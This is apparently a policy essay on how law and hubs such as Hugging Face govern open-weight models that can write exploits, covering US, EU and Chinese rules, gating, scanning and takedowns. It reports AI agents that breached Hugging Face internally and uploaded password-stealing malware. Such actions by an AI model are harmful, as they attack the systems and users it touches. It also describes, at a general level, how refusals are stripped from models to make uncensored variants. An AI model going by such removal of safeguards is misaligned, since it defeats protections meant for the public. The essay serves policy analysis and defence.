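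A government lawyer would probably argue that a limit on releasing model weights targets what the weights do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the ban because it targeted the program's function. That argument fits a model that writes exploits quite well. The developer could reply that the same weights also write essays and translate poems, so a ban would suppress a great deal of harmless expression to prevent one use.

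*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to make a ban final, and bear the burden of proof there. For AI models, this would mean a published standard, a short deadline, and a judge who could see the test results. The August framework would fail badly as a licensing system because nobody outside the process can read it, but it is voluntary and so needs less justification.

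### California, New York and Congress

State laws regulate how developers manage risk but let them decide whether to publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer "deploys" such a model by making it available to others to use, copy or modify, so posting weights counts as deployment, and the law does not exempt open models.

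California's SB 53 requires any developer of a frontier model to publish a basic report when it deploys one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This makes the thresholds that companies set for themselves enforceable, but companies can still change them if they publish the new version and their reasons.

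SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly for cyberattacks. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack may fall outside this part of the definition if a criminal uses a model to write the exploit but directs the attack personally. SB 53 handles the baseline problem well, because it lets a developer discount information that is already public, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

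Many open-weight models may never reach the computing threshold. A standard estimate of the computing needed for the main stage of training is

Operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would have to be trained on roughly 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a model built like Kimi K3 on that many would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, perhaps considerably. GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than the much larger Kimi K3, which suggests that the threshold is a poor measure of hacking ability.

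New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The legislature's original 2025 version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause could have blocked an open release, but the governor and legislature removed it when they negotiated the final text. Illinois has passed a similar law, which will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

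Three proposals before Congress are more ambitious, but none is law yet. According to Transformer's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
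| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator would have to act before the upload for a block to work |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The developer would need permission while it still controlled the weights |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and liability when a model takes unintended actions against third parties | The developer could owe damages for copies it can't switch off |

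The MONITOR Act would change the most for open weights because it would require approval before release, and anything later comes too late to matter. It is also the most vulnerable to the free-speech objection. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule seems to fit an accident like the Hugging Face breach better than a criminal's deliberate use of a model. The drafters would have to decide whether a developer remains liable after someone else retrains the model. If developers do remain liable, few companies could get insurance for publishing a capable model.

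All three would be hard to enforce against a developer with no business in the United States. A regulator could refuse to approve a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, but Moonshot could still upload it. The refusal would have a practical effect only if American hubs and cloud companies also had to turn away unapproved models.

### Limits on Chinese models in the United States

In July 2026, US officials threatened to act against the Chinese developers themselves. The White House's technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights a few days later.

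The Entity List would do little to stop Americans from using AI models with dangerous capabilities. It restricts sending items such as advanced chips to a listed company, but doesn't forbid downloading what the company gives away. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after the Commerce Department put it on the list in January 2025.

Treasury sanctions are stricter, because they can forbid nearly all dealings with a company. A US hub would probably have to close a sanctioned developer's account and stop selling it services. Copies and derivatives under other people's accounts would be a harder case. The Berman Amendment also stops the president from using the law behind most sanctions to block "informational materials" such as books and films. The customer that sued over Fable argued that the amendment protected Anthropic's models. A court that accepted this argument for a paid chatbot would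 presumably accept it for a file that anyone can download.

The US government could also use a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. According to the Harvard essay, the order is a poor basis for the directive against Anthropic because it was designed for imports. It would therefore suit a Chinese model better. Commerce used the resulting rules in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The government could cut off Kaspersky's subscriptions and constant updates, but GLM-5.3 needs neither. The order is also based on the same sanctions law, so the Berman Amendment could apply again.

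A ban on Americans' use of Chinese models would also raise free-speech problems. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda, in this case a copy of the *Peking Review*. The First Amendment protected the Americans who wanted to read such material, even though it did not protect publishers abroad. A researcher who wants to study Kimi K3 could make a similar claim, again assuming that weights are speech.

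A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would go further than these existing powers and ban imports of AI technology from China. Other limits cover only the government's own devices. Texas and New York, for example, banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025. These bans are much easier to justify because a government can choose its own software, but they target espionage and censorship more than hacking ability. A ban on business use would also not address the main danger, as Amodei pointed out. Uren opposes an outright ban partly because such models do useful security work, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face.

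### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts all but the most capable open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Under Article 53, developers that release a model with public weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to do the first two.

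The exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. By the formula above, a model built like Kimi K3 would reach the EU threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, so the largest Chinese open-weight models are probably near or above it.

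The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties don't forbid publishing weights, but the developer would have to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model being used for large-scale hacking when anyone can remove its refusals. If the Commission took this duty seriously, some models would be very hard to publish lawfully.

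Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025. Its commitment to protect weights from theft lasts until the developer publishes them, and doesn't cover a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The second exception makes sense for theft, since nobody needs to steal an inferior model. But each stronger open release then frees developers of weaker models from this duty, as in the Biden rule.

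Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open-source for the exemption if it requires separate commercial agreements for some uses or restricts users above a certain scale. Moonshot's $20 million clause for Kimi K3 would probably fail that test. Z.ai's clause for GLM-5.3 is harder to judge, because the guidelines allow limited safety conditions and Z.ai calls its requirement a security review. If either model has systemic risk, it would lose the exemption regardless of its licence.

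These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not propose changing these dates. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would mean little more than deleting the official page.

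A foreign developer has the same duties if it puts a model on the EU market, which can include making it available for download there. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must appoint a representative in the EU. *Beyond the Binary* warned that governance frameworks weren't ready for the risks of fine-tuning.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a person who makes and posts an uncensored variant does not take on those duties, even though the variant may be more dangerous than the original.

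### China

Chinese AI rules mostly concern services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies must keep out prohibited content, and some must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek must follow these rules when they run their own chatbots. But the measures exclude developers that don't offer a service to the public in China, so they largely don't cover uploading weights to a foreign hub.

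Chinese cybersecurity law forbids people to provide programs made specifically for breaking into networks, and rules from 2021 forbid tools made specifically for exploiting software flaws in harmful ways. A general model like GLM-5.3 probably isn't covered, because it also writes ordinary software, but a version fine-tuned only on exploits and advertised to criminals might be.

Chinese policy has favoured open release. In August 2025, China's cabinet published its national "AI Plus" plan, which encouraged open-source communities and projects with international reach. Zixuan Li, product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that openness was necessary for now to get people abroad to use the company's models. A Chinese developer that stopped releasing its models openly would therefore have given up a business strategy and official approval.

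By July 2026 there were signs that this might change. Uren cites reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of AI technology, including new open-weight models. He expects Chinese officials to grow uncomfortable with companies publishing powerful hacking tools whose safeguards anyone can remove. That is plausible, since Chinese companies and ministries run much of the same software as everyone else. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month later, so any such concern had not yet stopped a major release.

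China could restrict the export of model weights under existing law. The government keeps a list of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including recommendation systems like TikTok's. If it added the weights of advanced models, Z.ai would need a licence before posting them on Hugging Face, and ModelScope might have to block downloads from abroad. This could do more to keep strong new models off Western hubs than anything the US government has proposed, because it would apply to developers before they published.

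Chinese regulators can order technical measures against an overseas service that breaks the rules, and China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Chinese users can still get Western models from domestic hubs such as ModelScope.

### When a hub is liable

In the United States, a hub has strong protection against lawsuits over what users upload. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a criminal used a downloaded model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the hub, the hub would argue that the developer provided the weights and that the hub only stored them. The hospital might reply that weights are a defective product and not "information" as Congress meant the word in 1996. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

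Section 230 doesn't protect a hub from federal criminal law. But prosecutors would generally have to show that the hub meant to help with a crime, not just that it knew some users were criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack just because terrorists had used their ordinary services. A hub that promoted a model as a tool for breaking into banks would be at much greater legal risk than one that hosted GLM-5.3 among three million other models.

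The protection is also weaker for a hub that runs models itself, because the hub's computers produce the answer to a user's prompt, and a court could decide that the hub helped create it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. This is a good reason to put duties on hosted services, which see each request. It applies less well to a hub that only stores files, because the hub sees who downloads a model but not what they do with it.

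The EU has more detailed rules for hubs. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a developer that uploads its model to somebody else's repository is the provider, so the hub doesn't have to test it. The Digital Services Act does require a hub to let people report illegal content and to tell uploaders why it removed their content. If a hub learns that particular content is illegal and doesn't act promptly, it can lose its protection from liability. Governments can't require it to monitor everything that users upload. The heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face had 18 million registered users worldwide in September, though people who visit without an account also count toward the threshold.

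Most dangerous models are not clearly illegal content. A 2013 EU directive makes it a crime to distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the distributor intends someone to use it for that purpose. A notice about an uncensored variant that its maker advertises for ransomware could therefore oblige a hub to remove the page. A notice that GLM-5.3 scores 52% on ExploitBench probably would not, because people also use GLM-5.3 to write and repair ordinary software.

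## What a hub can refuse, restrict or remove

The law rarely forces a hub to take down a capable model, but a hub can set its own stricter rules. Hugging Face doesn't review models before they appear, so most of its decisions are about files that people can already download. It can put a warning on a model's page, leave the model out of its rankings, restrict or delete the files, and close the uploader's account.

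### What Hugging Face's rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Both clauses are reproduced in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, an entry in ConductAtlas, an archive of websites' terms. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to another ConductAtlas entry.

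The first clause depends on what the maker intended. It plainly covers a model trained to break into networks and advertised for that purpose. An uncensored variant is harder to classify, because its maker can say they designed it to answer questions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, makes this argument in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a Transformer investigation published on November 11. Weidmann says the program "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else.

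The second clause could cover far more. Any good coding model will generate malicious code if somebody words the request well, and GLM-5.3 in its original form wrote working exploits for testers. If Hugging Face took the clause literally, it would have to remove Z.ai's own upload and probably most other strong coding models. It evidently reads the clause more narrowly, perhaps because "attempts" implies a purpose, but read that way, the clause adds little to the first one.

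| Upload | Does the policy forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A developer's original model that can write exploits | Only on a very literal reading |
| A copy without refusals and with no stated purpose | Unclear |
| The same copy, with a description that recommends it for attacks | Yes |
| A copy with extra training on exploits, for authorised security tests | Unclear, since the training would help an attacker just as much |

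An uploader can turn a forbidden copy into an unclear case by rewriting its description, but the weights stay just as dangerous. A rule about advertising still has some use, since a beginner may need the advertisement to find the model and learn what it can do. But a hub that wants to prevent damage should care more about a model's abilities. However they are described, a small uncensored model that can't write an exploit adds little danger of this kind, while an uncensored GLM-5.3 is dangerous.

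Hugging Face could act against a model because of its dangerous capabilities without rewriting its policy. ConductAtlas notes that the company may moderate content outside its listed categories as the risks of machine learning change, although the policy doesn't define the criteria for doing so.

Hugging Face also has a stricter rule for child sexual abuse material and pro-terror material. After eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require uploaders to take steps to minimise the risk of people using their models to make either. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and doesn't act, eSafety can take enforcement action against it. A similar duty for hacking would require anyone who strips the refusals from a capable model to explain what they had done to limit misuse, which seems hard to do convincingly.

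### Scanning files and labelling pages

Hugging Face automatically scans uploaded files for code that would attack whoever downloads the model, but the scans don't measure whether the model could help that person attack someone else. Some model files can contain Python code that runs as soon as a program loads them, so a malicious model can steal passwords before anyone prompts it. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, the security company Protect AI checks models for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download anything.

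These scanners sometimes miss the malicious files they are meant to detect. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that got past them, with files compressed in 7z instead of the ZIP format the scanners expected. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an AI agent uploaded a password-stealing model that had no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning, though it disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day.

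Two days later, an outside researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious ones, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that two of the five were presented as uncensored models. Some people looking for a model without safeguards may therefore have downloaded a program that took over their computers.

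Hugging Face can evidently afford to check every file for known tricks, but not to test every model for dangerous abilities. Japan's AI safety institute spent about $679 to run GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. At that price, testing 3.27 million models would cost about $2.2 billion. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, Kerravala (2026) puts Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year and considers even its existing costs, such as storage and security scanning, a structural problem.

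But a hub has no reason to test every model. Most are far too small to write an exploit, and many don't produce text. Testing the 200 most downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads, would cost around $136,000 at the Japanese price. Hugging Face could also assume that an uncensored variant is about as capable as the original, so one test of GLM-5.3 would cover hundreds of copies. The GLM-5.3 test took 74 hours of running time, so a hub could hold back a new model for about three days while testing it. Hugging Face has no such waiting period, and adding one would be a big change for a site where anyone can publish in minutes.

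Labels are easy to add but don't do much. A page with the tag "Not For All Audiences" shows visitors a warning, which they can dismiss with one click. Anybody can propose the tag for a model, but Hugging Face tells them to wait for the model's authors to accept it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on the site and found the tag on only 1,916 of them, or 16.5%. Its definition of "uncensored" is broad and includes some models that never had refusal training. The paper takes the tag as a sign that Hugging Face had found a violation, but uploaders can add it themselves, so the company may have flagged even fewer.

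### Whether a gate could hold a restricted model

The uploader decides whether to gate a repository and who gets in. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, approval is automatic by default, so a user who agrees to share a username and email address gets the files immediately. An uploader can instead approve each person by hand and ask about their employer, country or plans. The uploader can revoke someone's access later, which stops further downloads but doesn't affect files the person already has.

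Hugging Face leaves it to the uploader to check people who request access to a model. When Meta first put Llama 2 on the site, people had to apply through Meta's own website. According to a reply in the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, Meta's employees decide on access requests and Hugging Face "does not intervene in principle". Makers of uncensored variants can restrict access in the same way. One of the uncensored copies of GLM-5.3 that Transformer found requires users to accept conditions written by its uploader.

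A careful developer could do much better than the default gate by approving only organisations it had already vetted and requiring the kind of evidence Anthropic asks for. Even then, gating would suit a model like Mythos poorly, because every approved user gets a complete copy of the weights. Anthropic can close a stolen account, but it could not recall those weights if they were stolen. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the files in a year, through theft or a disgruntled employee. That figure is invented, but it is not pessimistic. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one within a year is about 40% with 50 organisations, about as many as Project Glasswing started with, and about 87% with 200.

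Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the intruder in the July breach stole internal credentials. A hub that privately stored the world's best hacking models would attract much more determined thieves.

Gates also work badly when someone else has posted the same model without one. In another thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user who had waited a long time for Meta's approval was advised to download an ungated copy from a different account.

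Hugging Face says that developers commonly use gates for early research models before a wider release. This is sensible because a leak would only make the model public earlier than planned. Gates also produce a list of names, which might help an investigation, although it won't identify the leaker if everyone received identical files. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same controls for data. A developer could use them for biology documents left out of a model's training, but approved researchers could copy those too.

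To offer a restricted model safely, a hub would have to withhold the files from download and run the model on its own servers for vetted users. It would then be serving the model as Anthropic and OpenAI serve theirs, with the same need for monitoring and identity checks.

### What Hugging Face has taken down

Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports. If users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible, gating it, disabling access to it, or asking the uploader to make it private. It can also suspend or close the uploader's account, and an uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

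Hugging Face took down one hacking model but left similar ones up, according to Transformer's investigation. In July 2026, the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. But the same uploader still offered a very similar version of GLM-5.3, which supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Another account had a GLM-5.3 variant "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

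The unclear policy might explain why the uploader's other models stayed up, but not why the variant with the ransomware tests did, since that one seems to break both clauses. Perhaps nobody had reported it, or the staff had not yet dealt with it. Either way, the removal can't have limited access much, because a near-identical version stayed up under the same account.

Researchers disagree about whether Hugging Face should host uncensored variants. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation, reports that the ethicist Catherine Flick thinks their benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research underlies this method of removing refusals, would like people to be able to customise models without removing every safeguard. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey calls the variants a "natural magnet for the bad guys" but accepts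 that security professionals use them to investigate flaws. Hugging Face itself had trouble with refusals when it tried to analyse the July breach, so it knows first-hand why defenders want such models.

Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly before. In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, uploaded GPT-4chan, which he had made by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He had then let bots post the model's output on the board. Many researchers objected, and Hugging Face disabled access to the model within days, though copies continued to circulate. The company left GPT-J available. Lin and colleagues cite reports that criminals later used GPT-J to build WormGPT, a hacking assistant they sold on underground forums.

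Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Chinese President Xi Jinping singing but kept equivalent models of President Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

Sexual deepfakes are a better test of enforcement because the policy clearly forbids sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent. Even so, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that one user had uploaded more than a dozen add-on files for making fake nude images of political figures. Transformer and 404 Media had reported hundreds of similar tools the year before. Hugging Face had removed some of them, but most of the accounts Transformer had identified still existed.

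A month later, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Spaces, small applications that run in a browser on Hugging Face's site. Only 3% of the popular image and video Spaces they audited checked what the model produced, and none checked what users asked for. The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which never produced an image, and recorded 1,081 requests in a week. About 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those involved a minor. An AI model classified the requests and people checked a sample, so these percentages are approximate.

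Senator Margaret Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) then asked Hugging Face how it reviewed such tools and how many it had removed. Her letter cites a WIRED report in which the company said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That would be a good answer for downloaded models, which run on other people's machines, but it is much weaker for Spaces that run on Hugging Face's own servers. Although filtering a million applications that all handle prompts differently would be difficult, the company could start by requiring filters in the most popular ones. MLex reported that the European Commission was examining the findings.

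These cases suggest that clearer rules on hacking models would not be enough, because Hugging Face has tended to remove uploads that a journalist or many users complained about and leave similar ones in place.

### What removal achieves

By the time a hub deletes a model, others have usually copied it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 per original. The originals and copies mostly come from different people, so deleting an original leaves the copies online under other accounts, in formats that are easier to run.

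The number of originals also grew very quickly. After a program that removes refusals with a single command came out in late 2025, uploads rose from about 89 a month to about 338. (10a Labs relied on an AI model to classify the repositories and didn't check its accuracy, so all these counts are rough.)

Other hubs have copies as well. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models from Hugging Face on at least one of five other platforms. According to Faisal, when one of the malicious models from November disappeared from Hugging Face, a copy was still live on Ollama, a hub for models that people run at home. Even if every hub cooperated, people could still share files directly through torrents, as they did with LLaMA.

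A ban can prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai announced that it would stop hosting models of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised to archive them and moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. They were still there more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A hub that intends to remove dangerous models should probably not announce the date.

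Still, the people who saved the Civitai models went to a lot of trouble to get them onto another hub, which suggests that being on a hub matters. Most people use whatever is easy to find and run. 10a Labs also looked at 1,643 GitHub applications that use uncensored models. New applications began appearing much faster in mid-2025, after Ollama had made such models easy to install but months before the supply of models surged. Some 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

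Rankings also affect how many people download a model. In May 2026, a malicious repository posing as a privacy tool briefly became the top trending project on Hugging Face and collected about 244,000 downloads before the company removed it, according to CyberMaterial's *Malicious Hugging Face Repo Spreads*. Some of those downloads may have been automated, since its makers were manipulating the rankings. But about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, so a place in the rankings clearly brings many more. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* records that the policy lets the company exclude content from the rankings. This is much milder than removing the content from the site, and it would be a reasonable default for uncensored variants of any model that can write exploits.

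Making a model harder to find and download works best against people who aren't very determined. Woodward accepts that skilled criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from giving everyone a finished copy. A teenager who finds nothing on the first page of results may give up, while a ransomware gang will keep looking. But the teenager probably can't run a model the size of GLM-5.3 anyway, and anyone who can pay for the hardware can also download the model by torrent, so removal is least useful against the groups most able to misuse a very large model.

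But large models are also harder to distribute without a hub, which strengthens the hub's control. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 terabytes and take roughly 35 hours to download over a steady 100-megabit-per-second connection. A hub provides the storage and bandwidth for free. A torrent depends on volunteers who keep all the files on their own disks and share them for months, and fewer people will do that for an obscure variant than for a famous original. Lin and colleagues found no copies on the five other platforms for about two-thirds of the uncensored models they identified, so Hugging Face may have been the only convenient source for many of them.

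A hub could make each removal more effective by also deleting the model's derivatives. 10a Labs points out that three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and that measures against a few such accounts would do more than pursuing hundreds of small producers. However, closing those accounts would also remove many other models. One of the three has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as uncensored. Another disappeared from Hugging Face after the study, but 10a Labs says copies of that account's models remain elsewhere.

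Targeting the files would be more precise. A model's page often names the model it was derived from, and Lin and colleagues used these links to trace uncensored models through several generations. They tested 84 of the models they found, and all were uncensored. If outside researchers can do this, Hugging Face can too, and it could remove a whole family of copies within hours. Uploaders would start leaving out the links, but that would make their models harder for other users to find.

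Speed matters most when a hub tries to limit a model's spread. People had downloaded GLM-5.3 tens of thousands of times within days of its release, so no later decision by Hugging Face could have made it scarce. A hub could still keep an uncensored variant scarce if it notices the variant on the first day, when it has only a dozen downloads.

### GitHub and ModelScope

GitHub's rules are clearer and more permissive than Hugging Face's. Security researchers have long used the site to publish exploits, so GitHub forbids only content that directly supports unlawful attacks that are already causing technical harm. It makes an exception for projects that had a legitimate use before the abuse began. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict such a project, usually by requiring people to log in to see it. It treats removal as a last resort, tries to make restrictions temporary, and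 offers an appeal.

Under these rules, a GLM-5.3 variant for "offensive cyber" could probably stay up until somebody used it in a real attack, and perhaps after that. The rules make more sense for a single exploit than for a model. An exploit becomes less dangerous as people patch their machines, so GitHub can wait until most of the danger has passed, but an uncensored model can write new exploits for years. A login requirement would also do little about copies people had already downloaded.

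For some other harms, GitHub looks at what a tool is for. It bans AI projects designed or promoted for making sexual images of minors, extremist propaganda, or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. Hugging Face could apply the same approach to hacking. A model variant that had extra training on exploits and came with instructions for using it against live targets would then count as an attack tool, even if its makers described it as "for research only".

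ModelScope, the largest Chinese hub, operates under stricter law. China's Cybersecurity Law requires services where people publish information to check users' real identities, and to stop and report any illegal content they discover. The 2021 rules against tools made specifically for exploiting software flaws would give ModelScope a legal reason to remove a variant that someone advertises for attacks. Uploaders the authorities can identify also have good reason to be careful. In principle, ModelScope could remove such variants more thoroughly than Hugging Face does, but it is hard to say whether it does, because 10a Labs left ModelScope out of its count. ModelScope hosts the original Kimi K3, so it doesn't exclude models merely for being capable.

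### Hugging Face under Nvidia

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could change how the hub makes these decisions. The price of $12.93 billion is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue, and *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the deal as by far Nvidia's largest acquisition. The September 3 announcement gave no completion date.

In it, Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to the whole AI industry, keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder", and not require users to have Nvidia's chips to build on the site or run models through it. These promises are about competition, which matters because many of the site's users run models on rival hardware. They don't cover which models are too dangerous to host. If Nvidia took "every model builder" literally, it would be awkward to turn away a Chinese developer's strongest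 model, but the company could still remove uncensored variants.

Huang also listed safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve. Nvidia's help would solve the shortage of money, since a company that can pay $12.93 billion for a hub can afford to test the few dozen models a year that might be dangerous and to hire people to answer reports.

Nvidia's incentives are less reassuring. It sells the chips and says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it gains when more people download more capable models. According to Kerravala, Delangue wants the site to grow from 18 million users to 100 million in the next few years. A waiting period for new models would slow that growth a little and annoy the developers both companies most want to please.

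On the other hand, Nvidia depends on the US government for permission to sell advanced chips abroad. If officials asked it to remove a Chinese model, it would have more to lose by refusing than an independent Hugging Face would have had. The government might then use a private request to secure a removal it would struggle to impose by law, and users would have no published standard or court ruling in which to find the reason.
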